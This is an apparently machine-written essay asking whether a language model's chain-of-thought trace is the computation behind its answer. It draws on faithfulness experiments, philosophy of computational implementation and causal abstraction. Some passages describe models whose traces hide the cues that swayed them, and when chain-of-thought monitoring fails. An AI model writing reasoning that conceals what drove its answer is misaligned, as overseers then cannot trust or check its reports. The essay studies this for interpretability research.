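# When a chain-of-thought trace is the computation that produces a model's answer

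## What is being claimed when written reasoning is called the computation?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most current ones write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or a trace, and people tend to read it as showing how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the trace being an account of what the model computed.

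A model's written working can be correct without being how the model got its answer. For example, someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes 340 + 68 = 408. This is correct, since 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The model may have added the two numbers it had just written, or it may have recalled 408 from memory without using the written sum. It may instead have split the product into 10 × 24 and 7 × 24, and added 240 and 168 inside the network without writing either number down. The text is the same in all three cases, so reading it can't show which one happened.

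### How a transformer produces text

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The vectors at each layer and position are the network's hidden states.

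One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one token, either the top scorer or a random draw that favours high scores. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, sets the cycle out formally. Slightly simplified, it is

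ℓₜ = F(z₁, …, zₜ) and zₜ₊₁ = σ(ℓₜ),

where z₁ to zₜ are the tokens so far, F is the network, ℓₜ is the list of scores and σ is the rule that picks. Nothing in the cycle changes when the model passes from reasoning to answering. The 340 and the 408 come out of the same machinery.

Attention at each position can use the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. So when the model is about to write 408, it can use the tokens 340 and 68, the hidden states at those tokens, and the question. The network computed the hidden states at the token 68 from everything to its left, including 17 × 24, and they may already contain 408, 240, or nothing useful.

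*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a compact formula for this. Write x for the question, r for the trace and ŷ for the answer:

r ~ p(r | x), ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r).

The model samples a trace r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and then samples an answer ŷ from p(ŷ | x, r). It is difficult to call the trace the computation because the answer is conditioned on x as well as r, so it can depend on the question directly. If the answer had to pass through the trace, it would be sampled from p(ŷ | r), but ordinary language models do not work that way.

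### Where the written steps came from

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the practice under the name "scratchpad". Models of the time were bad at adding long numbers in one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. The team therefore trained models to write out the steps of school addition, including the carries, before the sum. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the larger models had some success with nine and ten digits, while models without a scratchpad failed completely at those lengths.

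A year later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect without any training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM model solved 57% of school-level word problems, up from 18%. Developers then began training models to write out their reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* described such "reasoning models" as being everywhere.

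The main aim throughout was to get better answers. Wei and colleagues called the trace an interpretable window on the model's behaviour, but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer "remains an open question".

### What would have happened otherwise

All three stories about 17 × 24 fit the finished text, so they can differ only in their counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. If the trace had read 350 + 68, a model that added the written numbers would have written 418, while a model that recalled the product would still have written 408.

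Such statements are mostly guesswork when they are about a person's reasoning. With a network, we can check them by stopping the model before it writes the sum, changing 340 to 350 in the text so far, and letting it continue. This is an intervention, which means setting one part of a system to a chosen value from outside and letting the rest run. Boman proposes comparing five conditions on the same question: a direct answer, the model's own trace, a correct trace supplied from outside, a trace with one small error, and an irrelevant trace of the same length.

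Editing the text can distinguish written addition from the other two explanations, but not memory from the hidden sum of 240 and 168, because both predict 408 after the edit. Telling those two apart requires intervening on the model's internals. This is one reason to doubt that a model's outward behaviour can settle the matter, as *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) argues.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any step in between. They found activity in the network that represented Texas. When they suppressed it and switched on activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an unwritten middle step, though the researchers also found signs of a shortcut running alongside it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues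 (2026) survey many more cases where models carry out steps in their hidden states or take shortcuts that skip them.

The matching test for 17 × 24 would be to find whatever represents 240 in the hidden states, change it to 250, and check whether the model answers 418. Finding that representation is the hard part. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

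### Four claims

"The trace is the computation" can now be broken up into four claims, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. The answer depends on the trace at all.
2. The answer depends on the content of the trace, and not merely on its length.
3. The written steps depend on one another in the way the text presents.
4. The trace leaves out nothing that mattered.

The later sections test these one by one. They come apart quite easily, even in a case as small as 17 × 24.

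Making the model answer immediately, with no trace, tests for bare dependence. If 408 becomes less likely, the answer depends on the trace. Wei and colleagues ran a version of this test in which the model wrote its reasoning after the answer instead of before it, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. But a trace might help only by giving the model more processing time, since each token it writes brings another forward pass. In that case, a row of dots might help as much as "340 + 68". Wei and colleagues also tested this, having the model write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots did not help, so for those models, on those word problems, the content of the trace seems to have mattered.

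The content of a trace can affect the answer even if the model doesn't carry out the written steps. Suppose that after 340 is changed to 350 in the written addition, the model writes 400 instead of the correct sum, 418. The edit changed the output, but the model didn't do the addition on the page. If the model were carrying out the written steps, it would write 418, and it would also write the correct sum after any other edit.

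Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They had three models of eight or nine billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and then their sum. They shifted one partial product at a time by a random amount of up to nine and checked whether the new sum changed by the same amount. They used the results to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states just before the sum, and applied it to new problems. Among traces where the written products did add up to the written sum, the probe indicated that the model had not got the sum from those products in about 29% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 23% for Gemma 2 9B and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B.

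Those shares are rough. Hong and colleagues attribute every such case to recall, but a hidden sum like 240 + 168 would give the same result, and so would a slip in adding the altered numbers. On the other hand, the test was lenient, since it counted a trace as genuine if the sum followed a shift in either of the two products. Still, more than a fifth of the tidy-looking sums failed the test even in the best of the three models, which is a large share.

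Sometimes we can tell without an experiment that a value in the trace cannot have come from the step written above it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when the correct value is 13, and a little later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides.

The last claim, completeness, is the hardest to define. Suppose the request for 17 × 24 comes with a remark that a colleague got 408, and the model writes the same line as before. It may have both added 340 and 68 and relied on the remark, but the trace would show only the addition. Most people would say that omission matters. Other omissions look harmless. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, in which the network combined something like a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with features that calculate. When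 asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as children learn to. Something similar may well happen within the single step from 340 + 68 to 408, and the trace doesn't include it.

Every trace leaves something out, so an omission alone can't disqualify one. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that putting every influence into words would amount to transcribing the entire forward pass. They ask only for the key factors, and they admit that nobody has settled which factors are key. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that one popular test treats incomplete traces as unfaithful, even though any text has to compress a computation that is spread across a network. Their title responds to a paper by Barez and colleagues, who agree on this point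 that a trace need not put every internal operation into words. The claim therefore has to be that the trace leaves out nothing important, and much of the disagreement between these authors is about what counts as important.

Barez and colleagues also list soundness, meaning that the steps should be correct reasoning. Soundness does not belong among the four claims, because a model can compute its answer through the trace and still make a mistake, as when it adds the written 340 and 68 and writes 418. This seems to be common in weaker models. In 26% of Llama 3.1 8B's multiplications, the written sum was wrong even though Hong and colleagues' probe indicated that it came from the written products. Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", but they include it in a set of criteria they consider jointly necessary.

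### Used and faithful

A trace is used when the model reaches its answer through it, and faithful when it correctly describes how the model reached that answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that is mainly about use, between computation, which is reasoning text that helps produce the answer, and rationalisation, which is text that justifies an answer the model already has.

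A model could use a trace that isn't faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model gets a problem that is too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, the model claims that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, gets 16, later adds 7, and answers 23. The model invented the dream, but the trace contains all the arithmetic, which may well have produced the answer. METR counts this trace as unfaithful under a strict definition and faithful under a relaxed one, and recommends thinking of traces less as narratives and more as tools the model uses.

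A written step can also describe a calculation accurately without helping to produce the answer. Suppose a network is asked for 17 × 24, adds 340 and 68 in its hidden states while processing the question, and then writes 340 + 68 = 408. The line accurately describes what the network did, but deleting it would not change the answer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found signs of both in real models. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and kept the cases where the model switched to that option. Then they fed the trace back one step at a time and measured the probability of the final answer after each step. In some small models trained on the traces of a stronger one, the cued option often grew more probable as the trace went on, although the trace never admitted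 to the cue. Some traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did admit to the cue, but the cued option was already probable before the first step and stayed so. "Faithful" here means only that the trace admits to the one planted cue. A rising probability shows that the answer came to depend on the trace, but not that the model followed the steps written in it.

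## What does it take for a physical system to carry out a computation?

A trace can be the computation behind an answer only if a physical system carries out the steps written in it. Philosophers of mind have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out, or "implement", a computation. Many have held that a brain has a mind because it implements the right computation, and that anything else implementing the same computation would have a mind too. To defend this view, they have to say when a physical system implements a computation. The most natural account seems to imply that a rock implements almost any computation.

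### The simple mapping account

Much of the debate is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and rules for which state comes next. One of the smallest has two states, A and B. Its rules are that B follows A and A follows B, so if it starts in A, it goes A, B, A, B for as long as it runs.

The pendulum of a clock seems to implement this automaton. If we count a swing to the left as A and a swing to the right as B, the pendulum does what the rules require. The simple mapping account generalises from cases like this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Computation in Physical Systems*), a system performs a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical states follow one another as the computation requires. It doesn't matter what the system is made of, or whether anyone has noticed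 the mapping.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early version of this account in the 1960s. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

### Putnam's rock

Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) works through Putnam's argument with a rock and the sequence A, B, A, B. Consider the rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Its atoms vibrate, and heat, light and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, even though it seems to do nothing. Putnam argues that, because of these influences, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.

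Let r₁ be the set of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₄. The sets don't overlap, because the rock never repeats itself. Now define two new physical states by pooling the sets:

a = the rock is in r₁ or r₃

b = the rock is in r₂ or r₄

If we map a to A and b to B, the rock's sequence over the four minutes, a, b, a, b, becomes A, B, A, B. On the simple mapping account, the rock implements the automaton just as the pendulum does.

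The same construction works for any automaton we choose. For example, if an automaton goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, we can map r₁ to A, r₂ to B, and "r₃ or r₄" to C. Under this mapping, the same rock has implemented that automaton too, during the same four minutes.

Sprevak points out that legitimate physical states can group together very different arrangements of matter. A rock can have the same thermal energy in countless ways, and a computer can hold the same symbol as different signals in different places. Such grouping therefore doesn't show that "in r₁ or r₃" isn't a real physical state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also declines to dismiss such states as unreal, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule them out.

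John Searle made a similar claim less formally. He said that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor, because so much goes on in a wall that some pattern in it must match the program. Searle did not prove this, but Jack Copeland later did, as Schweizer notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019). Mathematicians have since proved a comparable result for neural networks, provided that the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

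If these arguments are sound, a skull carries out any computation that the brain inside it does, so we learn nothing about the brain by learning that it carries out a particular computation.

### What would have happened, and what made it happen

The automaton's rule is that B follows A whenever the machine is in A. Putnam's construction shows only that b followed a on the occasions when the rock was in a that day. The counterfactual account of implementation also requires that the system would go on to b if it were in a, so the rock's history alone doesn't show that it follows the automaton's rules. Sprevak asks what would have happened if one extra photon had hit the rock at the start, or if the rock had been a trillionth of a degree warmer. It would probably have passed through total states that are in none of the four sets, and the mapping doesn't cover those. The pendulum passes this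 test because it will still swing right after it swings left, even if someone nudges it or warms the room.

The causal account requires that being in a *brings about* b. Putnam tried to show this by arguing that someone with unlimited mathematical ability, given the rock's state in one interval and the conditions at its surface, could calculate that it would be in b in the next. Chalmers objects that this calculation also uses the surface conditions during the next interval, which include all the light and heat that will reach the rock between 12:01 and 12:02. The rock's future follows from everything that will happen to it, but state a doesn't produce b on its own, so Putnam's claim that one state determines the other fails the causal requirement.

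A system can meet one of these two requirements without meeting the other. Suppose a lamp on a timer lights the rock every other minute, and we map "lit" to A and "dark" to B. Dark reliably follows lit, and would have done so if the rock had been warmer or the day cloudier. But the rock being lit at 12:00 doesn't cause it to be dark at 12:01, because the timer causes both. We could show this by shining a torch on the rock during a dark minute. Since the rock is now lit, it should be dark in the next minute according to the automaton's rule, but the timer switches the lamp on and the rock stays lit.

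Chalmers words his condition to cover cases like the torch by requiring the system to go from a to b however it came to be in a. With this wording, the counterfactual requirement accomplishes most of what the causal one does, and the obvious way to test it is to intervene on the system.

### Chalmers's account

Chalmers also requires that a system be able to follow the rules that a particular run doesn't use. Suppose we add two states to the automaton, C and D, which follow each other just as A and B do. If the machine starts in A, it never reaches C or D. A pendulum that only swings between A and B matches everything the larger automaton does on this run, but it doesn't implement that automaton. To do so, it would also need a state corresponding to C, and if it were in that state, it would have to go to D. Similarly, an adding machine must be able to do sums that nobody ever asks it to do.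 Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have questioned whether such unused machinery could matter to a mind.

One might expect these conditions to exclude rocks for good, but Chalmers shows that they don't. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever state it is put in. A wristwatch would do for the clock, and a mark on the rock for the dial. The four-state automaton then needs only this mapping:

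| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | C | D |

The clock moves from 1 to 2 whatever happens around it, so B reliably follows A, and the clock's own workings cause the change. C and D never occur while the dial is at 1, but if the dial were at 2, they would occur in the order the automaton requires. The only remaining problem is what happens after the clock's last reading, which Chalmers solves by assuming a clock that never runs out of states. So a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

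Chalmers accepts this result but attributes it to the kind of automaton involved. An automaton without input can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat, and a clock can do that. A mind, or any interesting program, behaves differently depending on its input.

Adding inputs and outputs constrains implementation less than one might hope. Chalmers compares two automata that receive numbers. One always outputs 0. The other works through a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. They behave identically but seem to be doing very different things. Suppose we give a system that always outputs 0 a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can map each memory state to the state the prime-testing automaton would be in after the same inputs. The system then satisfies every counterfactual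 the prime test requires, so it also "implements" the prime test. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks that, for automata of this kind, "we are stuck with it". This would mean that a system's outward behaviour and a record of its inputs are enough to determine how it gets its answers.

He traces the problem to the states, which are labels with no parts. His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values, each with a rule for how it changes. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each value on the list, and the parts must affect one another according to the rules.

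For example, a two-digit binary counter goes through [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1], and then starts again. The right digit flips at every step, and the left digit flips only when the right digit was 1. If we treat the four states as labels with no internal structure, the counter is just another fixed sequence, and a clock implements it.

If the counter has to have parts, we could put a separate clock in each half of the rock. In the left half, we map clock readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the digits 0, 0, 1 and 1. In the right half, we map them to 0, 1, 0 and 1. Left alone, the rock seems to count correctly. But suppose both clocks are at 2, so the counter reads [0,1], and someone turns the right-hand clock back to 1. The counter now reads [0,0], so it should go to [0,1] next. Instead, the left clock moves to 3 and the right clock to 2, which gives [1,1]. The left half only seemed to respond to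 the right half because the clocks were in step.

This test gets much harder to pass as the number of parts grows. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) gives the example of an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. To pass, a system must go to the right next state from each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, which a wall would be extremely unlikely to do by accident.

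Chalmers found one loophole. If every part keeps a full record of the state of every other part, we can again map the records to whatever we like. But with three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. No physical system could sustain that growth for long. Chalmers still thinks such a system shouldn't count as an implementation even in principle, and he suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, though he says he doesn't know how to spell this out.

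On Chalmers's account, computation is common. Every object implements the automaton with a single state, and a desktop computer implements many programs at once, so no single computation is "the" computation an object performs. But he claims that very few systems implement any given complex computation, and that whether a particular system does so is an objective fact.

### What counts as a separate part?

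Sprevak thinks that a rock still counts as computing under Chalmers's account. Whether it does depends almost entirely on the requirement that the parts be independent. Without that requirement, a single clock could be both digits of the counter. We would say that the left digit is 1 when the clock is at 3 or 4, and that the right digit is 1 when the clock is at 2 or 4. Chalmers rules this out by requiring each part to occupy its own region of space.

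Real machines often break that rule, so separate regions aren't necessary. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same place. Some early computers stored numbers as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, distinguished only by their timing. Modern computers move data around in memory while a program runs. Chalmers raised this last case himself, and he allows that some weaker kind of independence might be enough.

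Sprevak also argues that they aren't sufficient. Suppose we divide the rock into regions that touch. Each region is an ordinary physical object, so by Putnam's argument each one implements any automaton we like. We can then treat whatever happens at the borders as signals between the regions, and choose a mapping that makes them the right signals. Under that mapping, the whole rock goes through the states of any combinatorial automaton we choose.

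This works for a single run, but I doubt it still works if we turn one of the clocks back. Sprevak says the construction is easy to modify so that it also gets the counterfactuals right, but he doesn't show how. In the counter, the left half must respond correctly to *any* state of the right half, including combinations that never come up. If the mapping has to arrange this after the fact, the left half must carry a record of the right half's state, which brings back Chalmers's ever-growing records. Sprevak is more persuasive when he says that nobody has properly explained what makes two parts independent. He agrees that the idea of independence is sound and that a good account of implementation needs it.

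Other philosophers try to say what is wrong with pooling the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith requires physical states that are grouped together to be physically similar. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) give a more precise condition, which is that someone who knows the exact physical state must be no better able to predict how the computation will unfold than someone who knows only the computational state. The rock fails this condition, because someone who knows it is in r₃ knows that this is the third minute, while someone who knows only that the automaton is in A can't tell the third minute from the first. The clock and dial seem to fail for the same reason, which gives this condition an advantage over the plain counterfactual account.

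### The mechanistic account

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees with Chalmers that implementation depends on causes, but thinks a list of values leaves too many of them out. He imagines a machine of steel and rubber that reads a T or an F from a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter. Its reading head is so worn that it tears the paper. A combinatorial-state automaton can describe what the machine is supposed to do, but it can't predict that the paper will tear, because none of its values represents wear.

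Miłkowski cares about such failures because scientists use them to find out how a system works. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal from brain injuries about which processes are separate. Reaction times also help, because two methods can give the same answers but take different amounts of time. An abstract automaton does not specify how long its steps take.

On the mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions and work together to process something according to a rule. Miłkowski describes a mechanism at three levels: its smallest relevant components, the larger parts they form and how those parts interact, and the wider setting in which the mechanism does its job. The computation has to match the middle level, but we must also be able to identify the smallest components without knowing their supposed role in the computation.

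This excludes Putnam's rock, because the only reason to group r₁ with r₃ was that the automaton needed an A in the first and third minutes. No description of the rock's atoms would group them that way. Miłkowski allows a part to be spread over many components, as long as the components themselves give us a reason to group them.

The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer that is programmed to calculate one function but malfunctions and gives a wrong output. On a purely causal account, the computer has correctly computed some other function, but on the mechanistic account it has failed to do what it was supposed to do, which is also what most people would say.

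But the account has to explain where functions come from and which description of the lower level is right. Chalmers's doubt about telling natural states from unnatural ones applies to the choice of description too. On most versions of the account, the same computation could run in brass, silicon or nerve cells. Maley attacks that claim in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*.

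### Does a computation have to be about something?

An electrical component might output a high voltage only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage means 1 and low means 0, the component computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same component computes OR, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both mappings get all the causes and counterfactuals right, and both assign the two inputs to separate wires, so none of the conditions so far favours one mapping over the other.

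The semantic account settles the matter by what the voltages represent. Its slogan, from Jerry Fodor, is "no computation without representation". Oron Shagrir (*The Nature of Physical Computation*) is one of its main defenders. Sprevak also leans this way. He thinks we can explain what makes two parts of a system independent only by looking at what they represent. The account also makes it easy to deny that the rock computes, since being in "r₁ or r₃" doesn't seem to represent anything.

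The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections to the semantic account. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't mention representation, and a computer can rearrange strings of letters that mean nothing. A defender of the account also has to explain what makes a physical state represent something. If carrying information is enough, then every state of the rock represents something. If representation depends on how people choose to interpret the state, then the rock can compute whatever they like. Philosophers don't agree on a theory of representation that avoids both results.

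Some philosophers take positions in between. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* lists Michael Rescorla as a defender of both the counterfactual and the representational conditions. Rescorla thinks that a system must reliably follow the computation's instructions, and that only some computations have instructions that mention what the states represent. Frances Egan requires only mathematical content. Her example in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* is a theory of vision on which part of the visual system computes a particular function to find edges in an image, and its physical states stand for the function's inputs and outputs. Egan (2012) had argued earlier that models in cognitive science typically don't meet Chalmers's conditions, and that strange implementations like the rock do no harm, because what matters is how a system uses the computation.

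### Who does the work?

On Copeland's account, to compute is to execute an algorithm. To say that a system computes something, we need a specification of the algorithm and of a machine that could run it, and a way of labelling the system's parts that makes the specification true of the system. Copeland adds two conditions for an honest labelling. The specification must also be true of what the system would have done in other circumstances, and nobody may make up the labelling afterwards to fit the answer.

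Putnam's mapping fails the second condition. Nobody could have written down r₁ to r₄ before 12:00, because they are a record of what the rock went on to do. If we keep the mapping and watch the rock again tomorrow, we will learn nothing. Whoever makes up the rock's mapping has to work out the computation first, whereas we can fix a real computer's labels in advance and then learn something new by running it.

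I find this the clearest explanation of what is wrong with Putnam's rock, but it doesn't cover every case. A clock is predictable, so we could write out the clock-and-dial table in advance. The person filling it in would still have to do the computing, using the automaton's rules, but the mapping would no longer come after the event. To exclude the clock, Copeland has to rely on the other half of his account, which requires the system to have the machine's working parts as well as the right sequence of states.

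### Accepting that the rock computes

Schweizer thinks all these attempts to exclude the rock are a mistake. He keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain does. He agrees with Searle that computation isn't an intrinsic feature of matter. Which computation we find in a system depends on how we choose to describe it.

Schweizer rejects the assumption that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind. Without that assumption, the bucket poses no problem for a science of the mind, which starts with things people can do, such as learning a language or making a plan, and looks for computations that explain them. The bucket does none of these things, so there is nothing to explain. Schweizer adds that nobody thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering.

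This may answer the bucket objection in the philosophy of mind, but it leaves a problem about explanation that is unrelated to minds. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes about four times as long to sort a list when the list is twice as long. We would like to explain this by saying that the laptop uses a slow method called selection sort, and that it would have been quicker with mergesort. But if every system implements every computation, the laptop is already using mergesort, and the explanation fails.

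Curtis-Trudel's own answer uses an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, you can't answer until you know whether they mean cards or packs. The answer might be 52 or 1. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because only one answer is right once the question is clear. Curtis-Trudel thinks computation works the same way. Context determines which physical states count as which computational states, and once that is settled, a laptop that uses selection sort doesn't count as using mergesort.

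Chalmers and Curtis-Trudel disagree about whether implementation is objective, but they can agree on how to test a particular claim that a system implements a computation. Chalmers would say that a system simply does or doesn't implement a given computation, while for Curtis-Trudel it does so only relative to a way of describing the system. On either view, whoever tests the claim has to say which physical states count as which steps, preferably before looking at the result, then change one of those states and check whether the system still follows the rules.

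## How can one test which algorithm a neural network carries out?

Researchers can test a neural network more easily than a rock or a brain because they can read and change every number inside it. They also need to know exactly what should happen after each change, which the theory of causal abstraction specifies. A simple causal model, such as an algorithm, is a causal abstraction of a more detailed system if, given a mapping between them, the two respond to interventions in matching ways. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this as a condition for implementing a computation and illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand.

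### An algorithm as a causal model

One example is a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract thinking in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. Two triangles and two squares get a yes, and so do a triangle with a square and a circle with a star. Two triangles and a circle with a star get a no. Chimpanzees have solved the puzzle, but pigeons have not.

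One obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. It needs three equality gates, each of which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. If the four objects are A₁ to A₄, and each is either 0 or 1, the algorithm is

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

This is a causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a list of possible values and a function that sets its value from other variables. To draw the model, we add an arrow to each variable from the variables its function uses. Arrows run from A₁ and A₂ to B₁, from A₃ and A₄ to B₂, and from B₁ and B₂ to C. No arrow runs from A₁ to C, so A₁ can affect the answer only through B₁.

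An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and the answer C is 0. If we hold B₂ at 0, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 1.

### The matching condition

Write L for the detailed system and M for the simple model. The mapping has two parts. One part, τ, translates states of L into states of M, and the other, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on M. M is an abstraction of L if

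τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

for every intervention i in a set that the researcher has specified. On the left, we intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the simple model with it. Both routes must end in the same place. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the condition covers ordinary runs as well.

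The rock with two clocks fails this condition as an implementation of the binary counter, because the two routes end in different states after someone turns back the right-hand clock.

### A network that passes

The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for the puzzle has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit adds and subtracts the numbers below it and replaces any negative result with 0:

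H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂) and H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄) and H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)

K₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) and K₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)

K₃ = H₁ + H₂ and K₄ = H₃ + H₄

Y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄).

The printed paper omits the minus signs before the two 0.99s, but without them the network gets the answer wrong whenever both pairs differ. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* includes the minus signs in its code for a larger version of the network.

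In the mapping, the inputs X₁ to X₄ stand for A₁ to A₄. B₁ is 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 if H₃ and H₄ are equal. C is 1 if Y is 0 or less. The K units don't correspond to anything in the algorithm. The theory allows this because a simple model may leave out some detail.

Now we can perform an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input, the base, while giving part of the network the value it takes on another input, the source. Here the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 0, 1. We copy the values of H₃ and H₄, the units that stand for B₂, from the source run into the base run.

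| | X₁–X₄ | H₁–H₄ | K₁–K₄ | Y | B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Source** | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Base with H₃ and H₄ from source** | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the last row, K₁ and K₂ are both 0, so Y is max(0, −0.99 − 0.99), which is 0, and the answer is 1. The algorithm also gives 1, because B₁ on the base equals B₂ on the source (both are 0). This is a demanding test because the answer is 0 on both the base and the source, so a network that carried over either answer would have failed.

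We can check every other swap as well. With 16 inputs, there are 256 ways to swap B₁, 256 to swap B₂, and 4,096 to swap both from separate sources. Y depends only on the totals H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄, and each total is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a pair that differs. Y is 0 when the totals are equal and 0.01 when they aren't, so all 4,608 swaps agree with the algorithm. Geiger ran 2,048 swaps on the larger network, and all of those agreed too.

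The network can still give the wrong answer if we set its units to values that no input produces. Suppose both pairs match, and we set H₁ and H₂ to 1. They are equal, so according to the mapping B₁ is still 1 and the answer should still be yes. But H₁ + H₂ is now 2, which makes Y 0.02, and the network answers no. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both 1, since X₁ can't be both larger and smaller than X₂. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that the network produces on some input.

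### Scoring a partial match

Few real networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how close the match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the score is how often the network gives the algorithm's answer.

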